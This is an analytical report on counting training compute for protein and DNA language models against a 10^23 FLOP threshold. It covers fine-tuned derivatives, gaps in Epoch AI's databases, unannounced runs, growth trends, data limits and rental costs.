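ESMFold2 adds a folding head, a smaller network that turns the output of the language model ESMC 6B into a structure. Biohub kept ESMC 6B's parameters fixed while training the folding head. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports 6.2 billion parameters for the whole system. Biohub's *ESMFold2* model card lists only 0.2 billion, which must be the folding head alone.

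Under Epoch AI's rule, a model's training compute includes that of any pretrained model used as a component. ESMFold2 is built on ESMC 6B, so its total starts at 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, before any training of the folding head. Any other model built on ESMC 6B also exceeds 10^23 FLOP, however little training it adds.

Another rule would count only the new training. Biohub's model card gives no compute figure for ESMFold2, but the model's speed allows a rough estimate. The former EvolutionaryScale team, now at Biohub, reports that the model takes 15.8 seconds on an H100 chip to predict the structure of a protein with 1,024 amino acids. The chip can do at most 1.6 × 10^16 16-bit operations in that time. Training on an example takes about three times as many operations as making a prediction, so the new training would need at least 2 million examples of that length to reach 10^23 FLOP. In practice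 it would need several times more, because chips run well below their peak speed. Biohub had enough data for that, since it trained ESMFold2 partly on the AlphaFold database, which holds more than 200 million predicted structures. The new training probably used less than 10^23 FLOP, but the model's speed isn't enough to confirm this.

There is a good argument for including the base language model, because the same team found that predicted structures became steadily more accurate as the compute used to train it increased. A compute figure for the folding head alone would therefore leave out much of what makes ESMFold2 accurate.

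Counting only new training would also let developers avoid a threshold by splitting a run in two. EvolutionaryScale trained ESMC 6B in two stages, the first using about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the second about 8 × 10^22. If the company had published the first stage as a base model and called the second fine-tuning, the finished model would have counted as below 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI decides what is fine-tuning partly by whether the developers describe it that way, so if only new training counted, their wording could affect whether a model passes the threshold.

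But the inclusive rule gives strange results if every derivative counts as another model. Biohub also trained sparse autoencoders on ESMC 6B. These are small networks that translate the model's internal numbers into features people can interpret, such as a structure that many enzymes use to position a reactive atom. There is at least one for each of the model's 80 layers. A typical one has 16,384 features and therefore about 84 million parameters, and Biohub trained them on 8 billion tokens:

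6 × 84 million × 8 billion ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about one 60,000th of the compute used to train ESMC 6B. If the base model's compute were included, each autoencoder would exceed 10^23 FLOP, and this one protein model would add at least 80 entries to the list.

Including the base model is better for judging what went into a particular system. The counts of 5, 9 and 11 are meant to measure how many times someone has trained a biological model at this scale, so they include each large run once and exclude derivatives.

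The two versions of Evo 2 7B come from the same training run, but they probably fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 FLOP threshold when the compute estimate includes attention. Counting each model size once, at its final stage, avoids listing the same run twice.

### How many derivatives there are

Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, 253, or about one in five, are fine-tuned versions of existing models, so the rule for counting them affects a large part of the field. If including the original models' training compute put all 253 above 10^23 FLOP, the count would rise from single digits to the hundreds.

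Developers built 58 of the 253 models on ESM2, 15 on ProtBERT, and seven each on AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2. Most of these base models are below the 10^23 FLOP threshold, and none is clearly above it. The ESM2 count covers every size of that model, and only the largest is close to the threshold.

It is uncertain whether ESM2-15B was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Deciding that it was would add one model if each large run counts once, and up to 58 more if derivatives also count, depending on how many of them use the largest size. Fine-tuning would rarely add enough compute to affect whether a model passes the threshold. Epoch AI's documentation gives an example value of 5 × 10^16 FLOP for fine-tuning, about a two-millionth of the threshold.

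Epoch AI published this version of the database in February 2026, three months before anyone could download ESMC 6B. If ESMC 6B becomes as popular a starting point as ESM2, dozens of models will soon exceed 10^23 FLOP under the inclusive rule, even without another large training run.

There isn't enough data to count only new training. In June 2025, 60 of the 368 models in Epoch AI's main biology database listed a base model, but only 16 had a figure for fine-tuning compute.

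### Text models trained partly on biology

Galactica-120B took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and its data included UniProt and RefSeq, two large collections of biological sequences. It is not included in the counts above because, as Epoch AI noted, most of its data was text, so it was not trained "primarily" on biological sequences.

Epoch AI then asked whether a large text model could ever meet that condition by adding proteins to its training data. At an average of 200 amino acids each, and one token per amino acid, the 7 billion or so known proteins come to

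7 billion × 200 = 1.4 trillion tokens

A text model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically processes around 10 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore include every known protein and still have a dataset that was at least 85% text. The model would not count as biological, so the 10^23 threshold would not apply to it, and it would also be below the order's general threshold of 10^26.

The protein part of such a run would use a lot of compute for biological AI. A run of 10^25 FLOP over 10 trillion tokens uses 10^12 FLOP per token, so 1.4 trillion protein tokens would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than EvolutionaryScale used for its largest ESM3 model.

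Epoch AI's figure may be a little high for proteins, since the sequences in ESMC's training databases average about 150 amino acids. But it leaves out DNA. OpenGenome2, the dataset used to train Evo 2, has 8.84 trillion DNA letters. Adding those letters and all known proteins to 10 trillion tokens of text would make the dataset 51% biological, at one letter per token. If the model grouped six DNA letters into each token, as some genome models do, the biological share would fall to 22%. Whether a model trained on this data falls under the rule could therefore depend on how its developer split the DNA into tokens.

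Counting only the compute spent on biological sequences would avoid this, but it would also include many chatbots. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would reach the threshold if just 1% of its tokens were biological. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, 41 billion biological tokens would be enough, or about 0.3% of its training data. Applying the rule would require knowing how much protein and DNA sequence is in every large language model's training data.

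It is easy to mistake a fine-tuned text model for a huge biological model by combining its total compute with the data from fine-tuning alone. Llama-molinst-protein-7b, for example, is a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that its developers trained further on instructions about proteins. Most of the compute went into the original text model. If that compute counts, the original text should count as training data too, and the combined data is mostly text. The fine-tuning stage alone used data that was more biological, but far less compute.

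The same test applies to newer mixed models such as NatureLM, C2S-Scale and the protein model that OpenAI developed for the biotech company Retro Biosciences. Classifying any of them would require confirmed figures for total training compute, including that of any base model, and for the share of biological sequences in all the data used. The counts above exclude all three.

### What the databases cover

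Even for published models, compute figures are often missing. The table shows how many models had one in four versions of Epoch AI's data.

| Version | Models | With a compute estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trend analysis | 361 | 163 | 45% |
| June 2025 | 368 | 147 | 40% |
| January 2026 | 383 | 150 | 39% |
| Separate database, February 2026 | 1,196 | "Only a small subset" | Not given |

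The number of estimates fell between the first two versions even though the database grew, so Epoch AI may have removed some estimates or counted them differently.

Missing estimates matter less than these shares suggest. Four models in the low count (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 98B, ESMC 6B and Evo 2 40B) predate January 2026. Four out of 150 is just under 3%, and the same rate among the 233 models without an estimate would add about six models above 10^23 FLOP. The real number is probably lower, because Villalobos and Atanasov prioritized models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact when they expanded the database, and those models are the least likely to lack an estimate.

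Model size rules out many of the rest. The January 2026 figures come from Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Of the 159 models with a known parameter count, three quarters had fewer than 855 million parameters. A language model of that size would have to process 19.5 trillion tokens in training to reach 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as many as EDEN processed. This calculation doesn't apply to structure predictors, which use each parameter many more times.

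The Commission's dataset takes all 150 of its compute figures from Epoch AI, so it is not an independent check on them. The highest is 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, for Evo 2 40B. The Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026) announcement describes a dataset of 480 models, which is larger than Epoch AI's main biology database, but 383 of the models come from that database. Ruiz Serra and colleagues took the other 97 from literature reviews.

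The report's summary statistics can still be used to estimate the average compute of the larger models. Ruiz Serra and colleagues give the average training compute of the 150 models as 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP in the text and 6.3 × 10^22 in a table. The lower figure implies a total of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The four models in the low count account for about 4.2 × 10^24 of this. Three quarters of the 150 models each took less than 7.5 × 10^21, so together they account for at most about 0.8 × 10^24. The remaining 34 or so models therefore took at least about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or an average of at least about 1.2 × 10^23 each.

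If the published statistics are right, at least one more model in the database must be above 10^23 FLOP. There are probably several, since most biological models in this range are well below that threshold. They are most likely text models adapted for biology, because Epoch AI counts the compute of their base models. Some could also be models trained on other kinds of biological data. The largest model in the dataset by parameter count, EXAONE 2.0, analyses images of tissue rather than sequence data and is listed with 300 billion parameters. A model of that size would cross the threshold after training on 56 billion tokens.

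The low count may also be missing a biological sequence model that is in the database. Checking would mean going through the entries above 10^23 FLOP one at a time, because a simple count would also include text models, image models and derivatives.

Epoch AI built its larger 2026 database mainly by searching for papers, which leaves a different gap. The search began with about 34,000 results from academic search engines and a preprint server, which language models then filtered. Epoch AI excluded a further 165 papers because it would have had to buy them individually. The researchers added well-known models by hand, but a company model with no paper and little publicity would probably not appear.

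### Runs that nobody has announced

Epoch AI argued that very large training runs attract attention, and used this to defend its estimate of how fast training compute has grown. That estimate depends on the largest models, whereas a count of models above 10^23 FLOP also includes much smaller ones.

A run of exactly 10^23 FLOP costs under a million dollars, too little to attract attention. It takes about 2,900 days on one H100 at 40% utilisation, so a company with 256 of them could finish in 11 days. Matching Evo 2 40B would take the same company about eight months and cost well over ten million dollars. That would be harder to keep quiet, though a large drug company still could. Epoch AI's argument is therefore fairly convincing about the size of the largest run, but rather weak about the number of models just over 10^23 FLOP.

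Good performance attracts attention only if the developer publishes it. EvolutionaryScale and Basecamp Research had reason to publish, because both offer other people access to their models. A pharmaceutical company that uses a model to find its own drugs has much less to gain from publishing, because it makes its money from the drugs. Describing the model could also reveal to competitors what data the company has and which problems it is working on.

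The known models don't indicate how common such secrecy is, because their developers chose to announce them. The list of known models would be the same whether there were no hidden runs or twenty.

BioMap has probably trained other models with more than 10^23 FLOP. In the first half of 2023, it had the chips and data for a run at six times that threshold, and xTrimoPGLM-100B belongs to a wider family of xTrimo models. A later model of the same size would cross the threshold with only a fifth as many training tokens. But adding a later xTrimo model to the list would require a published compute figure, or its active parameter and token counts.

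Some models are missing from counts only until their developers announce them. xTrimoPGLM-100B probably passed 10^23 FLOP in February 2023, and its developers first described it in July. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, an interview about the 2026 release of ESMC, Sal Candido of Biohub says the team built the model about a year and a half earlier. Outsiders already knew about ESMC because EvolutionaryScale had announced it in December 2024. If the company had waited until the weights were ready to release, every count until May 2026 would have missed a model trained with more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Any count made in December 2026 probably misses some models that developers have already trained and will announce in 2027.

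## How fast the largest runs have grown, and what could hold them back

Evo 2 40B, which the Arc Institute announced in February 2025, had the largest known training run of any biological model at the time, and no published compute figure had passed it by December 2026. In the 19 months before the announcement, the record grew about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated faster growth, at 8- to 10-fold a year in a 2024 report and 3.7-fold a year in a 2025 one. A shortage of new protein data may explain part of the slowdown, but DNA data is still plentiful, and larger models still seem to do better.

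### Epoch AI's two estimates

For its 2024 report, Epoch AI charted the training compute of 46 models published between 2018 and 2023. The runs varied so much in size that a single growth curve fitted them poorly, so the researchers removed the smallest. With no principled cut-off to use, they tried dropping the bottom 20%, 30% and 40% of models in each 365-day period. Depending on the cut-off, training compute grew 8.7 to 10.4 times a year, doubling in less than four months. Epoch AI's estimates at the time were about 10 times a year for language models and 4 times for computer vision.

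For its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI put protein and DNA language models in one group and specialised models in another, and kept only models that were among the four largest in their group when they came out. That left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. The researchers also allowed the growth rate to change once. They tried every month that had at least five models on each side, and chose the one that gave the best fit.

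For language models, the best date was May 2021, and growth since then was 3.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 6.0. For specialised models, growth since May 2022 was 2.2 times a year, with an interval of 1.1 to 7.4.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A single curve fitted to data from 2018 to 2023 averages fast early years with slower later ones. The 2024 fit also kept at least 60% of the models in each period, so it describes the field as a whole. If many labs moved from a few graphics cards to a cluster, the 2024 method would show rapid growth even if the largest run stayed the same size.

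Epoch AI repeated the 2025 analysis with only the single largest model at any time, and with the ten largest.

| Models kept | Language models, recent growth per year | Specialised models, recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 4.0 (2.0 to 7.5) | 2.3 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Four largest | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.2 (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Ten largest | 2.7 (0.7 to 8.3) | 4.3 (0.3 to 22) |

Keeping more models lowers the estimated growth rate for language models and raises it for specialised ones. With the ten largest, the interval for language models runs from shrinking by 30% a year to growing more than eightfold a year. Epoch AI chose the four largest as a compromise, because keeping only the largest leaves 11 models in each category, while the top ten include many that are far from the frontier.

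The evidence that growth slowed at all is also weak. Epoch AI compared fits with and without a change in growth rate using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and allowing a change lowered the score for language models by 2.09. By the usual conversion, that makes a change about three times as well supported as steady growth. When Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times, the 90% interval for the difference ran from 37 points in favour of a change to 4 points against it. The date of any change is uncertain too. If the fit requires at least three models on each side of the change instead of five, the interval for the date runs from June 2019 to February 2024.

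### The estimates against the record

Later announcements provide a simple test of the growth rates. BioMap and Tsinghua University announced xTrimoPGLM-100B in July 2023 at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Evo 2 40B followed in February 2025 at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a 3.75-fold increase in 19 months, or 2.3 times a year. The table shows what each growth rate would have predicted, starting from xTrimoPGLM-100B in the middle column and Evo 2 40B in the last.

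| Growth per year | Largest run by February 2025 (FLOP) | Largest run by December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 8 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3.7 times | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 times | 1.8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Largest published figure | 2.25 × 10^24 | 2.25 × 10^24 |

If the largest runs had grown 8 to 10 times a year, they would have reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by February 2025, roughly nine times the compute used to train Evo 2. Growth of 3.7 times a year would have led to more than twice Evo 2's compute, though Evo 2 is within the range that Epoch AI's interval allows.

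The result depends a lot on the starting point. xTrimoPGLM-100B used nearly eight times the compute of ESM2-15B, which Meta had described a year earlier. From ESM2-15B in July 2022 to Evo 2, growth was 3.7 times a year, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. The record up to early 2025 is therefore compatible with the 2025 estimate but not with the 2024 one, because growth of 8 times a year from ESM2-15B would also have taken the largest run past 10^25 FLOP by then.

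Both estimates fit the 22 months since Evo 2 less well. The largest 2026 model with a published compute figure is EDEN, at 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below Evo 2. At 3.7 times a year, the record would have reached 11 times Evo 2's compute by December 2026. Even at 2 times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, it would have more than tripled. If Evo 2 is still the largest run, the record has grown by an average factor of 2.1 a year since ESM2-15B, or 1.5 a year since xTrimoPGLM-100B.

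Growth may not have stopped, because records come in jumps and a developer may already have trained a larger model without announcing it. One run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would put the record back on the 3.7-times trend, but no developer of a model above 10^23 FLOP has published plans for a run that large.

One 2026 model may exceed Evo 2 on a technicality. Hugging Face's *Carbon-X* page describes a model with 15 billion parameters and tags it with both "dna" and "qwen3", the name of a family of text models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Carbon-X was built on a Qwen3 text model of that size, its total includes the compute for the text model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 36 trillion training tokens for three smaller Qwen3 models. With the same number of tokens, the base model would have taken

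6 × 15 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

or 1.4 times as much as Evo 2. Most of that compute would have gone into text, so it says little about the growth of biological training. To match Evo 2 through DNA alone, a model of this size would have to process 25 trillion DNA tokens.

### Whether larger runs still pay off

Developers have a reason to keep scaling if larger runs keep producing better models. For proteins, the most direct evidence that they do comes from EvolutionaryScale's ESMC models. The company tested how well the models had learned which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the test takes the model's 300 most confident guesses and counts how many are right. EvolutionaryScale used a trend fitted to small training runs to predict the larger models' scores, and the predictions were about right. It describes the returns as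 "non diminishing" up to 6 billion parameters.

That description is true only on a logarithmic scale. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP improves the score by about as much as going from 10^23 to 10^24, but the second step takes ten times as much compute.

EvolutionaryScale says that ESMC 300M performs about as well as the 650-million-parameter version of ESM2, an older model from the same team. ESMC 300M takes less compute to run, but it took about three times as much to train. Its training used 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^21 for the ESM2 model, which was trained on about 1 trillion tokens.

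Scale has also helped with some practical problems. According to the former EvolutionaryScale team, ESMFold2 correctly predicts how an antibody attaches to its target in 50% of test cases from the sequence alone. AlphaFold 3 does so in 47% using alignments, which are sets of related proteins lined up letter by letter. Both figures have a margin of 2 points, so the two systems are nearly tied. Latent Space's *ESM*, the notes to a podcast with Alexander Rives of Biohub, presents the result as a victory for plain models trained on large and diverse data. According to the notes, antibodies change too fast to have useful alignments, which puts AlphaFold at a disadvantage. The notes also acknowledge that the new system learned partly from AlphaFold 2's predictions, so scale alone doesn't explain the result.

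For DNA, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the EDEN models' perplexity by about the same percentage, a pattern known as a power law. Basecamp Research reports exponents of 0.058 on its own data and 0.047 on OpenGenome2. If the trend holds, lowering perplexity by a quarter would take about 140 times as much compute on Basecamp's data and about 450 times as much on OpenGenome2. If the largest runs keep growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, increases of that size would take six years or more.

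Brixi and colleagues also found that the larger Evo 2 model had lower loss, meaning smaller prediction errors. But it was trained on nearly four times as many tokens as the smaller one, so the improvement could come from its size, its longer training, or both.

The evidence from xTrimoPGLM-100B is mixed. Chen and colleagues reported a power law for it, and it beat ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. But its perplexity on hidden amino acids was 10.81, compared with 10.98 for ESM2-15B, an improvement of less than 2% for nearly eight times the compute. Extrapolating a trend that Cheng and colleagues fitted to smaller protein models gives a perplexity of about 9.4. Part of the shortfall may come from the model's second training phase, which mostly trained it to generate proteins rather than predict hidden amino acids. Perplexity on unfamiliar test proteins may also improve more slowly than the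 trend suggests.

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina argue in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) that larger training runs already no longer bring gains. They trained models with 5 million to 650 million parameters on up to 20.8 billion amino acids, each in a single pass, and found that the loss always levelled off at about 2.4. One 35-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 11.43 after an hour on a single H100 chip. That is close to the perplexities of ESM2-15B and xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took at least tens of thousands of times as much compute.

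There are good reasons to doubt the general conclusion. Serrano and colleagues took the scores of the two large models from another paper instead of running all three on the same proteins. Their formula also puts the best model size for a budget of 10^17 FLOP at 50 billion parameters, which is unworkable because a model that large would use up the budget after about 330,000 amino acids, or roughly a thousand proteins. Cheng and colleagues, who used more varied data and up to 10^21 FLOP, found that the loss kept falling, to about 2.0. The plateau may therefore be specific to small models trained on one database, though the two loss figures aren't strictly comparable because the data and set-up differ.

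### How large a run the known proteins would support

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the public databases held nearly ten times as many protein sequences as the largest training runs had used. Biohub has since trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, and Profluent has trained ProGen3 on more than 3.4 billion, according to Air Street Press' *Biology has scaling laws too*, a post on an investor's blog. If the public databases still hold around 7 billion sequences, the largest training sets now cover 40 to 50% of them.

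How much compute that data can support depends on how developers divide a budget between model size and tokens. Cheng and colleagues measured the best division. They set seven compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each one, and found the size with the lowest loss. About 260 models went into the fit. With C for compute in FLOP, N for parameters and D for tokens, their results for models that predict hidden amino acids are

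N = 6.19 × 10^-8 × C^0.776

D = 2.02 × 10^6 × C^0.230

and for models that generate proteins from left to right,

N = 1.26 × 10^-3 × C^0.578

D = 123 × C^0.422

These rules assume the model never processes the same protein twice. Solving the second formula in each pair for C gives the largest run that a given amount of data supports in one pass.

| Data for one pass | Amino acids | Hidden-letter models (FLOP) | Left-to-right models (FLOP) |
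|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' own dataset | 194 billion | 5 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 |
| The three databases behind ESMC | 416 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 |
| All 7 billion known proteins, at 150 amino acids each | 1.05 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 |
| All 7 billion known proteins, at 200 amino acids each | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^23 |

All known proteins would provide enough data to train a left-to-right model with 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B used. The largest ESM3 model used more compute than that.

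The much higher figures for hidden-letter models are less believable. The exponent of 0.230 is so small that doubling the data multiplies the supported compute by 20, and any error in the exponent has a similarly large effect. The run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would also need a model with about 3 trillion parameters, 30 times as many as the largest known protein model. The last row applies the formula to a budget more than 10,000 times the largest that Cheng and colleagues tested.

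Cheng and colleagues found that, in the range they tested, a model could be 80% larger or 40% smaller than the optimal size and perform almost as well. But a smaller model needs more tokens to use the same compute, so it uses up the data sooner.

If compute grows 3.7-fold a year, the same formulas imply that left-to-right models need 74% more tokens each year and hidden-letter models 35% more. The databases are growing more slowly. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of sequences grew by 20% in MGnify and by 7% in the better-annotated UniProtKB. Data growth of 20% a year would support compute growth of about 1.5-fold a year for left-to-right models and 2.2-fold for hidden-letter models.

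Those rates are close to how fast the record has grown since 2022, but that may be a coincidence, because no developer had used all the available proteins. Also, the record-holder since February 2025 is a DNA model, which has a different limit.

### What happens when developers repeat the data

Training on the same data repeatedly helps up to a point. The developers of all three protein models above the threshold did this. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters for 200 billion tokens, or 13 passes, on UniRef50, a database that has 15.2 billion amino acids after similar sequences are removed. They tested the models on 3,000 newer proteins with no detectable similarity to the training data.

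The larger left-to-right model improved less than expected for its size. The larger hidden-letter model overfitted severely, so it kept improving on the training proteins while getting worse on others. Cheng and colleagues think hidden-letter models memorise faster because they can use the text on both sides of a gap. They tried three ways of repeating the data, and the 3-billion-parameter model overfitted with all of them. Adding metagenomic proteins, which brought the dataset to 194 billion amino acids, solved the problem.

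Overfitting seems to depend on how much distinct data there is for each parameter as well as on the number of passes.

| Model | Unique tokens | Unique tokens per parameter | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter test model | 15 billion | 5 | 13 | Overfitted |
| ESM2-15B | 20 billion | 1.3 | About 45 | Marginally better than the 3-billion-parameter ESM2 |
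| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 200 billion | 2 | About 5 | Better than ESM2-15B on most tasks |
| ESMC 6B | 416 billion | 66 | About 15 | Gains in line with the trend from smaller runs |

ESMC 6B went over its data more often than the test model that overfitted, but it had 13 times as much distinct data per parameter, which supports the view that variety is the main constraint. ESM2 fits this view less well. Its 3-billion-parameter version also made about 45 passes over a small dataset, yet it remained useful enough for Meta's family of models to become the most popular base for fine-tuning. Training settings probably matter too, although neither Cheng and colleagues nor Meta used dropout, a common technique that discourages memorising by switching off random parts of the model during training.

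Repeating data can raise the compute ceiling for protein models considerably. If four passes were as good as four times the data, which is optimistic, the full stock of known proteins would support a left-to-right run of about 10^25 FLOP, 27 times as much as a single pass. Protein data therefore doesn't set a hard limit at 10^24 FLOP, but larger runs would depend increasingly on repeats, each adding less than the last.

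### How much room is left in DNA

DNA models have more room to grow. Evo 2 40B processed only slightly more tokens than OpenGenome2 contains, and that dataset was selected from a much larger supply of sequences. GenBank, the main US archive of DNA sequences, added 31% more entries between 2022 and 2023.

The best division of compute between model size and data hasn't been measured for DNA, but text models offer a rough guide. For text, a run of 10^25 FLOP calls for around 10 trillion tokens. If the same held for DNA, one pass through the 8.84 trillion letters of OpenGenome2 would support a run of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, three to four times as large as Evo 2's. A shortage of DNA therefore can't explain why no published run has passed Evo 2.

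The quality of the extra DNA may be a bigger problem than the quantity. Most of the remaining DNA in animal and plant genomes lies outside genes, and Evo 2's developers had to favour the regions around genes to get good results. If DNA letters differ this much in value, a larger model would learn less from the trillions of extra letters than their number suggests.

### Similar results for less compute

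Developers have less reason to do larger runs if they can get the same results with less compute. Martínez and colleagues report that ProtModernBERT roughly matches two older protein models, ProtBERT and AMPLIFY-120M, with up to 80–90% less training compute. Their figures show a saving of 90% against ProtBERT but only 64% against AMPLIFY-120M, and the compute figure for ProtModernBERT is doubtful.

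In the same paper, the AMPLIFY model with 350 million parameters took nearly three times as much compute to train as the 120-million-parameter version and did only modestly better. ESM2-150M often got the best results, though it used less training compute than either AMPLIFY model or ProtBERT. Martínez and colleagues suspect that the choice of training proteins and the way the model learned from them explain its performance.

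But all these models were trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, so the comparison shows that good design can beat extra compute among small models, but not whether it can at 10^24 FLOP. Some of the tests were also too easy to reveal much. For example, models without the initial training already did well at predicting which parts of a protein have no fixed shape.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, has built a DNA model called GPN-Star that learns more from each letter. It compares the genomes of related species, aligned by matching positions, which makes it easy to see which letters evolution has preserved. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型解读三十亿碱基的“语法”*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says that GPN-Star was trained on a few processors in days or even hours, while Evo 2 needed more than 2,000 chips. GPN-Star identifies harmful mutations in people and a few other well-studied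 species. It can replace Evo 2 for only some tasks, because Evo 2 can also write new DNA.

Cheaper training methods don't necessarily lead to smaller runs, because a developer can use them in a large run and get a better model for the same money, as has often happened with chatbots.

### What the new data programmes will add

In 2026, Epoch AI concluded that data holds biological AI back more than compute does. Funders are now spending heavily on data, but mostly on measurements other than sequences.

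The largest programme is the Virtual Biology Initiative. Biohub announced commitments of $1.8 billion to it on 7 October (*International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data*, 2026). Biohub is providing $500 million, the US Department of Energy more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta a combined $300 million. The remaining $500 million or so, more than a quarter of the total, is the past cost of existing datasets that the National Institutes of Health will contribute.

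The initiative will record the responses of many kinds of cells to interventions, take near-atomic images of the inside of cells, and film cells in living tissue. Protein and genome language models can't train on such data directly. The data could support other kinds of large models, but the 10^23 FLOP threshold wouldn't cover a model trained mainly on cell images instead of sequences. The programme may also produce some new sequences, because the Department of Energy's contribution includes the Joint Genome Institute, the source of most of the protein clusters used to train ESMC.

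AlphaGenome 2, Google DeepMind's latest genome model, reads a million letters of DNA and predicts how active the genes are in a particular type of cell. Its developers trained it on human and mouse cell atlases, which record gene activity one cell at a time. More raw DNA could not have taught it which genes are active in which cells, because nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genome. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that it finds twice as many of the DNA variants that alter gene activity in specific cells, at the same precision.

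Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, thinks that even the cell atlases are too limited. The best current method for studying a white blood cell kills it and measures about 20,000 variables once, which misses how the cell senses and reacts to its surroundings. Plesa would rather have instruments that can follow living cells than more data of the same kind.

Biohub doesn't seem to be prioritizing a much larger protein run either. When Benchling asked Sal Candido in 2026 which constraint the team wanted to break next, Candido named AI agents that can reason with the help of ESMC, and better understanding and curation of its training data.

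Basecamp Research is the main exception, because it collects new sequences. The company has raised $140 million from investors including Anthropic, Nvidia and the UK's sovereign AI fund to gather rare DNA and train models on it (Ingham, 2026, *Basecamp Research raises $140m to train AI on the world's rarest DNA*). Basecamp's own scaling results suggest that such DNA improves a model faster than public data does, though the company stands to gain from that conclusion. If it doubled the 9.7 trillion letters of DNA used to train EDEN and trained a model of the same size on the full set once, the run would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Evo 2 took.

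## How many future models a fixed line would catch

If the threshold stays at 10^23 FLOP, about 20 publicly known protein and genome models will probably be above it by the end of 2028, up from about nine in December 2026. The plausible range is 7 to 40. A training run of that size costs about $200,000 in rented chips, so cost alone will stop few companies.

A threshold's coverage can be measured in three ways. The number of models above the threshold determines how many reports a government office would have to read. Their share of all biological models shows how much of the field the rule exempts. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, the most important measure is whether the threshold catches the most capable ones, since it could catch 40 models and still miss the best protein designer.

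### What a run of 10^23 FLOP costs

An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations per second performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the run takes

10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 chip-seconds ≈ 70,000 chip-hours

That is one server with eight chips running for a year, or 64 chips for six and a half weeks.

The price depends on how the developer rents the chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a lower figure from transactions and a higher one from advertised rates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists what Amazon charges for chips reserved and paid for in advance.

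| Type of price | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $119,000 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $165,000 |
| Transactions, October 2026 | 2.74 | $192,000 |
| Implied rental price, November 2026 | 2.95 | $207,000 |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | 3.53 | $247,000 |
| Amazon, reserved in advance | 5.97 | $418,000 |

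At $2.95 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.1 million, well below Epoch AI's estimate of "high millions of dollars". Amazon's price would double the cost to $4.2 million. If the developer also used its chips as inefficiently as BioMap did for xTrimoPGLM-100B, at 18% of peak speed, the cost would reach $9.3 million. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore reasonable if chips are expensive or used inefficiently, but a careful developer could pay much less.

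Under the same assumptions, training with 10^23 FLOP costs about $200,000 to $900,000. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) similarly puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. These figures exclude salaries, data collection and the trial runs before the final one.

Large technology and drug companies can easily afford this, and so can well-funded start-ups and research institutes. Basecamp Research, for example, has raised $140 million. Training its largest EDEN model would cost about $4 million at the November price for H100s, or about $9 million at the price of the H200s Basecamp used, which EconoTimes put at $6.88 an hour.

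Universities develop most of the biological models in Epoch AI's 2026 database. A university group with a large grant or access to a shared cluster could do one 10^23 FLOP training run, but it would have little money left for mistakes. If the cost of a run halved to about $100,000, many more groups could consider one, and at $50,000 it would be an ordinary item in a grant application.

Rental prices have recently risen, though, with one-year H100 contracts up almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Even if prices stay the same, a developer can cut the chip time by nearly half by using 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, as Evo 2's developers did for much of theirs.

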